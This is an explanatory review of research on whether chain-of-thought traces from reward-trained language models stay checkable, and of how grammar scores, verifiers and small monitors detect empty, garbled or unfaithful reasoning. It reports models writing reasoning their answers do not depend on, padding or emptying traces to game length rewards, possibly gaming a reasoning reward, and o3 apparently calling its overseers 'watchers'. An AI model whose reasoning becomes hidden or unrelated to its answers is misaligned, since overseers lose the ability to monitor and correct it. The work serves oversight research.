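The most direct evidence about reasoning traces comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion, rewarding only the final answer. The 40 training tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. For each task, a model trained on 20,000 examples and could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

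To measure what the researchers call sufficiency of reasoning (SR), a program first deletes the model's answer from the trace. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then derives an answer from what is left, once with the question and once without. Its instructions are to follow the trace and use no outside knowledge. If q is the question, t′ is the trace without its answer and ŷ is the verifier's answer, then:

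SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

The pen problem shows how the SR differs from a grammar score. With the answer deleted, the telegraphic trace becomes "12 pens = 4 groups. $2 each. So". A verifier can multiply four by two without seeing the question, so the SR should be 1. The empty trace becomes "The price is known. The total follows from these facts. The total is", and nobody could work out $8 from that. If the verifier used the question to find the answer, its two responses would differ and the SR would be 0.

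On 17 of the 40 tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average SR fell during training. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and it fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The choice of verifier made little difference, since results with GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97 with the original results.

Training on answers alone does not always have this effect. On the hardest problems in a competition mathematics collection, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn to write better reasoning when they need it to solve the problem, and that many ReasoningGym tasks do not require it. The models were small, and larger ones that write thousands of tokens may behave differently.

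### Whether the failing traces were grammatical

Yu and colleagues published examples but did not run a grammar checker or an acceptability classifier. The table shows traces from training that rewarded only the answer, for five tasks on which SR ended close to zero. The grammar was judged by eye.

| Task | From the trace | Grammar | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sudoku | "I will deduce the missing numbers" | Correct | Every deduction |
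| Go problem | "Black should play a move that maximizes their capturing potential." | Correct | The move |
| Futoshiki, a number puzzle | "Player needs to solve the Futoshiki puzzle" | Missing article | The whole solution |
| Changing a grid of numbers | "Then, removing the 2nd row." | Sentence fragments | The grid after each change |
| Counting the 1s in a binary number | "antuor canoogle encoding and about, elsewhere as it were" | Garbled | The binary number and the count |

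A grammar score would very likely miss the first two and might miss the third, where the only fault is a missing "The". It should catch the garbled trace. The fragments might also get a low score for being incomplete sentences, but that is an unhelpful reason. Rewriting "Then, removing the 2nd row" as a full sentence would remove the error, but the reader would still not know what the grid looked like afterwards.

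The researchers chose these five examples as illustrations, so the examples cannot be used to estimate how often a grammar score would miss a failing trace. They do show that both kinds of failure can come from the same form of training. A Llama model failed in a third way on the futoshiki task. Its entire trace was "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions that showed it where to write.

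Comparing grammar scores across checkpoints might not reveal the decline either. In one example, a model had to find the orthocentre of a triangle, the point where its three altitudes meet. Early in training, the model explained what an altitude was and that the solution lay where the altitudes crossed. By the end of training, it wrote only "Use the formula for the orthocenter of a triangle", followed by general symbols for the corners. Both versions are grammatical, so a grammar score would hardly change.

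Simpler signals might work better. For the smallest Qwen model, SR had a correlation of 0.59 with trace length. GPT-4o-mini also rated traces with high SR as more likely to contain concrete intermediate steps and explicit calculations. A developer who removes equations before scoring the grammar may therefore discard some of the best evidence that a trace contains an argument. Length alone is a risky signal, though, as the BABEL essays showed.

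### Good answers with unused reasoning

Accuracy can rise while the traces get worse because a model may not need its trace. Yu and colleagues measured this by cutting off each trace after every token and making the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability it gives its eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is:

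CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model already assigns nearly all its probability to one answer before it starts writing, cutting the trace barely changes that probability, and CIR is close to 0. This was the case for many tasks. CIR for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18.

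The researchers then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the version that wrote traces was on average about five percentage points less accurate than the version that did not. On the remaining tasks, writing traces improved accuracy by about 18 points. On the first group, the model could learn to answer just as well without the text, and the reward did nothing to keep the text informative.

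A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the trace contains a usable argument. A developer who checks a trace's grammar and its answer could approve the sudoku trace whenever the model fills in the grid correctly.

### Adding a check on the steps

A defender of grammar scores could reply that nobody designed them to judge arguments, and that a developer can add a second tool to check whether the steps lead to the answer. The table applies this idea to the pen traces with a verifier that receives each trace without its answer or the question.

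| Version | Expected grammar score | Can the verifier reach $8? | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prose | High | Yes | Followable |
| Telegraphic | Low | Yes | Readable shorthand |
| Garbled | Low | Perhaps | Needs a human reader |
| Well-formed but empty | High | No | Missing argument |

The verifier alone would identify three of the four cases. The grammar score helps with the garbled one, because a strong verifier may recover an argument that a person cannot. The scrambled text still contains "twelve", "four", "three" and "$2", and a capable model might guess how they fit together. Yu and colleagues recommend a very strong verifier, which makes this more likely. If a trace passes the verifier but has a low grammar score, someone should read it to see whether it is shorthand or text that only a machine can decipher.

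To save money, a developer might run the verifier only on traces with low grammar scores. Suppose 100 of 10,000 traces are garbled and 300 are well-formed but empty, and the grammar score flags 90% of the garbled traces and 10% of all others. The verifier would then examine 1,080 traces. Even if it made no mistakes, it would find 90 garbled traces but only 30 empty ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about 32 empty traces, so selecting traces by grammar score is no better than selecting them at random for finding empty ones.

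The evidence is discouraging for using simple checks on the links between sentences to catch well-formed text that carries no argument. *Automated Evaluation of Written Discourse Coherence Using GPT-4* (Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein, 2023) compared two ways of rating the coherence of 500 answers from an English test. One used simple features, such as the words that sentences share and repeated references to the same thing. The other gave GPT-4 a scoring guide and six examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with expert raters was 0.39 for the simple features and 0.81 for GPT-4. Agreement between two experts who rated the same answers was 0.93.

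Combining GPT-4's rating with the simple features gave almost the same result as GPT-4 alone. A grammar score might add more than those features did, but the result suggests that a simple measure can become redundant once a capable model has rated the text. GPT-4's coherence ratings also reflected spelling, which came up in 43% of its explanations when it disagreed with the human rater and in 30% when they agreed. Naismith and colleagues suspect that it was too sensitive to spelling mistakes. A model used to check reasoning could have a similar bias against shorthand, in which case it and the grammar score would raise false alarms on the same traces. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may be better at separating form from content.

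### Bad arguments that could pass both checks

Text can be grammatical and lead a verifier to the right answer even when its argument is wrong. Yu and colleagues give an example from competition mathematics but don't mention the mistake. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5.

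After training, the model's trace described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Two of these points lie outside the region. But the triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area is also 4.5. The trace is in clear English, contains explicit calculations and ends in the correct answer. If a program deleted the 4.5, a verifier could still recover it by computing half of 6 × 1.5. To catch the error, a tool would have to check whether the triangle's corners follow from the lines described earlier.

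The verifier's result can also be misleading when its answer differs from the model's. In another trace, a model counts ten swaps for each of two ways to rearrange a string, then concludes that the minimum is −1 because the two counts are equal. With the −1 deleted, a verifier would probably answer 10 with or without the question. SR would then be 1 by the formula, although the steps do not support the model's answer. Comparing the verifier's answer with the model's would catch this case.

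That trace came from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues added SR to the reward. Average SR rose and accuracy stayed about the same, but rewarding a measure can train a model to raise its score without improving its reasoning. For example, a trace could repeat the question, so that the verifier can solve the problem without the reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested for this with a stricter version of SR that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and still found an improvement.

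Finally, a sound and readable argument may have played no part in producing the answer. A person can check it and learn whether the answer is right, but not how the model arrived at it. No tool that uses only the text can detect this, because the words would be the same either way. Measuring CIR requires access to the model's probabilities and a new prediction at every cut, which takes a lot of computation. When Yu and colleagues used CIR as a reward, they reduced the computation by dividing each trace into ten parts instead of testing every token.

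## What traces from trained models look like, and what a grammar score would register

Some of the strangest reasoning text on record comes from o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. Its traces contain phrases such as "parted disclaim marinade", but its answers are readable. OpenAI does not give the public access to its models' full traces. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* explains that outsiders who want to study such text therefore have to reproduce it in open models.

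Researchers have found several kinds of odd text in these traces, including some caused by faulty hosting rather than training. They mostly graded the text with language models, not with error detectors or acceptability classifiers, so the results those two tools would give must largely be inferred from the published transcripts.

### o3's vocabulary

"Vantage", "illusions", "overshadow" and "disclaim" are all English words, so a spelling check would pass them. An error detector would probably mark something in "parted disclaim marinade", but the phrase isn't close to any correct sentence, so any suggested edits could be few and arbitrary. A classifier trained on CoLA would probably give the phrase a low score.

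The word "watchers" is a harder case, because o3 seems to use it for the people who oversee it. A sentence such as "The watchers may see this" is short and grammatical, so both tools should pass it, even though someone looking for misbehaviour would want to read it first. Counting unusual words would work better. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in o3's traces as in ordinary web text.

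Outcome-based training may not be the only cause. In the few published traces from before o3's safety training, repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are much rarer, although some words have already taken on new meanings. If a grammar score fell between the checkpoints before and after safety training, that training would be a more likely cause of the drop than the reward for correct answers.

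Apollo Research also found that non-Latin script made up 0.016% of GPT-5's reasoning tokens and 0.55% of those from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentences around them. At about 29 tokens per sentence, the higher rate could affect up to one sentence in six. An English classifier might give all of those sentences low scores, even though a bilingual reader could follow many of them.

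### Gibberish from a faulty host

In 2025, Arun Jose reported that open models often wrote gibberish too. Jose gave 14 models graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, without the usual multiple-choice options. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each trace, with higher scores for less legible text. Anthropic's Claude models were the only reasoning models that never produced illegible traces. The open model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.30. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, averaged only slightly higher, at 4.59, even though DeepSeek had tried to make R1 more readable.

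One R1 trace on a chemistry question included "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that a badly configured server was the cause. Several companies have hosted R1, and on a faulty setup the model produces what nostalgebraist calls "token soup" in both its reasoning and its answers. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host. Both runs used 100 questions with three attempts at each.

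| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.305 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (nostalgebraist's run) | 2.280 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts used the same reduced-precision format, so precision does not explain the difference. No trace from the second run scored above 5. On the questions where Jose's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the second run. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes a separate attempt that also found no garbled text from R1. Jose replied to nostalgebraist that the evidence was convincing and that the original paper did not properly support some of its claims.

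A grammar score would very likely have detected the token soup because the text was so ill-formed, but a developer who saw the score fall might have blamed training. To test for a hosting fault, the developer could run the same checkpoint on two hosts and score the final answers as well as the reasoning. If the answers are garbled too, or the problem appears on only one host, the server is the first thing to check.

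### What the judge counted as illegible

Legibility scores also depend on which language model grades the traces. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that different graders gave inconsistent scores with the same prompt, although GPT-4o was consistent when it scored the same traces again. Traces that switched languages got worse scores even when they were largely coherent, as did traces in which the model was confused but a reader could still follow the text.

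The least legible R1 trace from that attempt scored 5. In it, the model works through a four-step organic synthesis and keeps correcting itself, often after the words "But careful". Nearly all of the trace is ordinary English, so an error detector would probably find little to mark. The detector might be a better guide to this trace's legibility than the legibility score, because a chemist could follow the model's doubts as they arise.

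GPT-4o's comments on grammar also deserve some suspicion. It used the same phrase, "some syntactical errors", for each of the three lowest-rated traces in nostalgebraist's run. A detector could easily check this because it marks the specific words it flags as errors. If it found no more errors in those three traces than in the rest, the comment would look like a stock phrase.

### Junk between sound sentences

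*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a deliberate attempt to produce illegible reasoning, made through SPAR, an AI safety research programme. The researchers further trained two small models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They varied the randomness of the text, the reward or penalty for moving away from the original model, and the length budget.

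xAI's Grok 4 Fast graded readability from 0 to 100. Its prompt asked about five things: whether the text was in English, its grammar, its word choice, how easy it was to understand, and whether it was too terse or too wordy. Because the judge returned a single number, nobody can tell how much of a low score came from grammar. Telegraphic text could lose marks for both its missing words and its terseness.

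The most effective way to produce strange text was to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If z(i) is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / [e^(z(1)/T) + e^(z(2)/T) + …]

A token that is one-thousandth as likely as the most probable one at a temperature of 1 is one-hundredth as likely at 1.5. So over a trace of several hundred tokens, the model will write many more words that do not belong.

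At a temperature of 1.5 with a small bonus for unpredictable text, accuracy on grade-school problems rose or stayed level while the traces filled with odd tokens. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus eliminated most or all of the odd tokens.

In one of these traces, Carrie wants an $800 phone, can trade in her old one for $240 and earns $80 a week. Scraps of code, emoji and characters from several scripts interrupt the text, once in the middle of "babysitting". But two junk-free sentences contain both calculations, $800 − $240 = $560 and $560 / $80 = 7 weeks.

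A reader can skip the junk and follow the argument, so a low score for the whole trace would be a false alarm. If two clean sentences scored 0.95 and two damaged ones 0.05, the average would be 0.50. The developer would still want to know that junk was spreading through the model's text, and a grammar score would probably show it early.

Some junk tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in training runs with different random seeds, so a list of odd tokens from one run might help a developer detect the same problem in another. This may not work for subtler changes, because Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that models can develop a different way of writing in each run.

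### Junk in place of filler

When the SPAR researchers trained the smaller model on about 64,000 more varied problems, it eventually wrote some junk even after they turned the temperature back down to 1. In one trace, on an arithmetic problem, the model writes "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees", with junk in place of "I" or "We". A later line begins with Chinese characters and continues "calculate the total".

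An error detector could repair the first line by replacing "FFFFFF" with "I". The edit would be correct, but the line was already clear enough to follow. A classifier might give the same line a low score because nothing like "FFFFFF" appears in linguists' example sentences.

The trace also omits the calculation, which neither tool would detect. It gives the two numbers and mentions adding them, but the model writes "4 + 6 = 10" only in its visible answer. Anyone can supply the missing sum here, but on a harder problem, a developer who scored only the trace would see the junk flagged and get no warning about the missing calculation.

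The comparison with ordinary training was less clear than these examples suggest. On problems the models got wrong, the control model trained at a temperature of 1 wrote less readable traces than the model trained at 1.5. The researchers could not explain this, but they suggest that a model trained at a high temperature may first learn to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens, which would make its text cleaner when the temperature is lowered.

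### Symbols after a finished solution

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from the version they started with. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the token probabilities of the two versions. When the penalty is part of the reward, it takes this form:

Adjusted reward = r − β × KL

Here r is the reward for the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. The SPAR researchers tried values of β from −0.1 to 0.1. They thought a negative value, which rewards the model for diverging, might lead it to invent a private language.

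Instead, models often found an easier way to diverge. In one trace, the model correctly adds five activities to get eight hours, misreads an instruction about how to present the answer, repeats itself for a while, and then writes "!$" hundreds of times. A reader can easily ignore the symbols, which come after the useful part.

Repeated text could lower an average grammar score a little or a lot, depending on how the software splits the text into sentences. Suppose a trace has 12 clean sentences that score 0.95, followed by 300 copies of "!$". If the software treats all the copies as one sentence that scores 0.05, the average is 0.88. If it treats each copy as a separate sentence that scores 0.05, the average is 0.08. A simple check for repeated text would avoid this problem.

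At a temperature of 0.3, models trained with a negative β, which rewards divergence, often still wrote fully readable text, even after two passes through the training problems. High temperature seems to have given the models the random tokens they needed to earn the divergence reward without losing accuracy.

### A budget of 50 tokens

A length budget produced the clearest example of a miss. The SPAR researchers told the 7-billion-parameter model how many tokens to write and reduced its reward for any deviation. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, B is the budget, n is the response length and α is a scaling factor, the reward has this form:

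Reward = c − α × |B − n|

After a short run of 8,000 examples with budgets of either 10 or 500 tokens, the model used about 270 tokens when asked for 10. Its accuracy was 86.5% with the 10-token budget and 88.8% with the 500-token budget. When it had 500 tokens to fill, it sometimes invented a second problem to lengthen its response.

In a longer run, every problem had a budget of 50 tokens. By the end of about 30,000 examples, the model had mostly stopped doing useful calculations and was adjusting its text to hit the target exactly. In one problem, A runs a 200-metre race in 18 seconds and beats B by seven seconds, and the task is to find the winning margin in metres. The trace begins, "The speed of A and B are known." The model then wrote that the difference in their times is known and gave the answer three times as 14 metres.

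The correct answer is 56 metres. B runs 200 metres in 25 seconds, or 8 metres per second, so B still has 7 × 8 = 56 metres to run when A finishes. None of this appears in the trace, and no reader could tell where 14 came from.

A detector should flag the agreement error in "speed" and "are" and change "speed" to "speeds". That is one edit in 35 tokens, counting full stops, or about 2.9 per 100. Flachs and colleagues' better system made about 1.8 edits per 100 tokens on ordinary web pages, so this trace would look only a little worse than normal prose. The telegraphic pen trace, which a reader can follow, would have about 21 edits per 100 tokens.

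A classifier might also give the first sentence a low score. If it scored that sentence 0.30 and the other four 0.95, the average would be 0.82. Correcting "speed" to "speeds" might raise the average to 0.95, but the trace would be just as useless. The coverage measure from Emmons and colleagues is better suited to detecting this failure because the missing calculation should lower the coverage score.

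The researchers also lowered the budget gradually. The model eventually wrote about 180 tokens per response, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. It often planned its work in the trace and did the calculations in the visible answer. For example, one problem asked for the whole number k for which 2^x + x − 8 equals zero somewhere between k and k + 1. In the trace, the model planned to check the function's sign at different whole numbers but never checked any. It then gave the correct value, 2, in the visible answer. The whole trace is grammatical, so a good grammar score would not be evidence that it contains the reasoning.

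### Fluent text that drifts

A reader of the SPAR write-up, williawa, described a different result from a length target. Williawa was training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to make forecasts and rewarded traces of roughly 1,000 tokens, plus or minus 200, but the traces drifted into odd language. A target of 600 tokens with a wider range produced normal text, while a target near 1,600 produced complete gibberish.

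In the surviving example, the model forecasts whether Nintendo will announce a new console before Sony releases one. One sentence, "Sony often pushes backward while Nintendo more often leans forward," is grammatical but has no clear bearing on the forecast. Other sentences start normally and lose their structure halfway through.

A detector would flag the broken sentences and pass the one about pushing and leaning. The average score might fall, but by less than the loss of meaning warrants. This is weak evidence about how common such text is, because williawa had deleted the logs and the experiment had another purpose. It still suggests that grammar and meaning can deteriorate at different rates within the same trace.

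### A weaker model as the reader

Roytburg and colleagues, who tested how well weaker models could use partial traces, did not look for strange words. Their readers were two small models, with 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. Let μ(x) be the share of problems that the small models get right after reading the first x% of each trace. First-order transfer utility is the average of μ(x) over 50 steps:

First-order transfer utility = [μ(2) + μ(4) + … + μ(100)] / 50

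A trace can score well on this measure by stating the answer early. Suppose the race trace had named the correct answer, 56, in its third sentence. A weak reader that copied the answer without calculating anything would be correct after the third, fourth and fifth sentences, which gives a score of about 0.6.

The researchers therefore added a second measure. If h(x) is the share of traces for which a small model first gives the right answer at x%, then:

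Second-order transfer utility = −[h(2) × ln h(2) + h(4) × ln h(4) + … + h(100) × ln h(100)] / ln 50

This score is 0 if the small model always first succeeds at the same point and 1 if its first successes are spread evenly over all 50 points. A model whose traces all gave the answer in the third of five sentences would score 0. A model could also score high by stating its answers at random points, so a high score doesn't guarantee good explanations.

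Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for the third-highest accuracy, at 70%, and ranked first and third on the first-order measure, while GPT-OSS-120B, another strong model, ranked low. So a highly accurate model can still produce traces that weaker readers can use easily. R1's ranking also fits the finding that its traces are normally readable when the model runs properly.

The team then asked small models to judge whether mathematics traces were correct. Some of the mistakes occurred naturally, and a larger model had inserted the others into correct traces. The F1 score below gives equal weight to precision and recall.

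| Model that wrote the traces | Accuracy | Transfer rank | Monitor F1, inserted mistakes | Monitor F1, natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.901 | 0.846 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.832 | 0.470 |

Across models, the rank correlation between first-order transfer utility and the 3.8-billion-parameter monitor's precision was 0.90 on inserted mistakes and 0.87 on natural ones. The correlation for natural mistakes fell to 0.48 after the researchers controlled for trace length. On logic puzzles, transfer utility predicted precision but not recall. On graduate-level science questions, it predicted nothing useful after they controlled for length, probably because the small monitors lacked the necessary knowledge.

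An average grammar score would probably not reproduce the transfer ranking. Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68, but an average does not rise just because a trace has more steps. Roytburg and colleagues also tested three reward models, which score the quality of responses for use in training. Two scored whole responses and one scored individual steps. Across individual traces, their scores had almost no correlation with first-order transfer utility (−0.09 to 0.02). An acceptability classifier, which scores one sentence at a time and is not trained to judge reasoning, seems unlikely to do better.

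### Expected reactions by type of damage

The third column below gives what researchers measured or observed. The last two columns are predictions based on the transcripts and how the tools are built.

| Kind of text | Can a reader follow it? | Measured or observed | Expected from an error detector | Expected from an acceptability classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of odd words, as in o3 | Often not | "Overshadow" up to 60,000 times as frequent as in web text | Some marks, with no clear correction | Low scores |
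| An ordinary word with a private meaning, such as "watchers" | Only if the reader knows the meaning | o3 appears to use it for overseers | No marks | High scores |
| Foreign words that fit their context | Yes, for a bilingual reader | Higher illegibility scores from GPT-4o | Possible marks on each foreign word | Unpredictable, probably lower |
| Token soup from a faulty host | No | Average illegibility of 4.305, compared with 2.280 on another host | Many marks, perhaps still too few | Very low scores |
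| Junk between sound sentences | Yes | Accuracy stable or rising during training | Marks on the junk | Low for damaged sentences, high for the rest |
| Junk in place of filler | Usually | Correct answers despite occasional junk | Replacements or deletions | Low or middling scores |
| Repeated symbols after a solution | Yes | Correct reasoning often intact | Depends on how it handles symbols | Depends on sentence splitting |
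| Fluent text that drifts | Partly | One surviving example from a forecasting model | Marks only on broken sentences | Mixed scores |
| Empty text under a 50-token budget | No | Little useful calculation by the end of training | One mark in the race trace | Mostly high scores |
| A plan without its calculations | Only in part | Accuracy down to 47% as budgets shrank | Few or no marks | High scores |

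Both tools are most promising for detecting token soup and inserted junk. Simpler checks, such as the share of non-Latin characters or the number of repeated tokens, can also detect much of the junk. They take less compute and are easier to interpret. A grammar score would add most where real English words are in the wrong order, which a character count cannot detect.

The table cannot show which kinds of damage are most common, because researchers chose many of the transcripts for being unusual and some of the training pressures were deliberately unrealistic. To estimate how useful a score would be in practice, a developer would have to sample a model's traces at random, label the kinds of damage in them and run both tools on the same text.

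### Useful shorthand or harmless residue

Odd text might be a private shorthand that helps the model reason, or it might be residue that training leaves in place because it does not stop the model from reaching the right answer. A low grammar score would fit either explanation, but only shorthand would hide reasoning from the reader.

The main evidence that illegible text is useful comes from Jose's experiments with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. Jose cut each trace where it first became illegible and made the model answer immediately, and wrong answers rose by 36%. But the cut also removed any readable steps that came later. If a trace on the pen problem read "Twelve pens make four groups. Marinade. Four times $2 is $8", cutting it before "Marinade" would also remove the multiplication. The drop in accuracy may therefore be weak evidence that the strange words themselves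 are useful.

Jose also sampled 100 traces for each of 100 questions and compared legibility with accuracy. Less legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others, with almost no correlation overall. This counts against the idea that the strange text is a superior way to reason but, as Jose noted in reply to nostalgebraist, does not rule out that it helps a little. A model might benefit from illegible reasoning even if it could have done better with readable reasoning. Jose thought hosting problems were less likely to have affected the QwQ results than the R1 results, but was not confident.

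The SPAR transcripts fit the residue explanation better. The readable sentences contained the reasoning, and the model could not explain its odd tokens when the researchers asked. The model's failure to explain them is weak evidence, since a model may be able to use a token without being able to describe what it does. The length budgets were a more direct attempt to produce useful shorthand, but they failed, and the model guessed when the budget was too small.

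Some shorthand may just imitate human notes. In puzzles about the order of events, DeepSeek V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each full word takes one token and each abbreviation takes two, so one 92-token passage would have taken 89 tokens with the full words. These abbreviations would probably lower a grammar score, even though most readers could learn them quickly.

Leftover junk tokens could also become useful to the model later in training. A commenter on the SPAR write-up argued that once junk is in a model's traces, training can reward any occasional use the model finds for it. The SPAR runs were short, and the researchers suggest that a model might learn to reason with such tokens in a longer run. A check that found the junk harmless at one checkpoint might therefore need repeating at the next.

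The SPAR researchers describe a better test, which they credit to Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher. A developer would delete the gibberish from a set of traces, train one copy of the original model on the cleaned traces and another on the unedited ones, and compare their accuracy. This avoids giving a model edited text unlike anything it normally writes, which could lower its accuracy even if the deleted words were useless. If both copies were equally accurate, the gibberish was probably residue. If the copy trained on cleaned traces was less accurate, the deleted text probably contained something useful, and a reader of the cleaned traces would miss it too.
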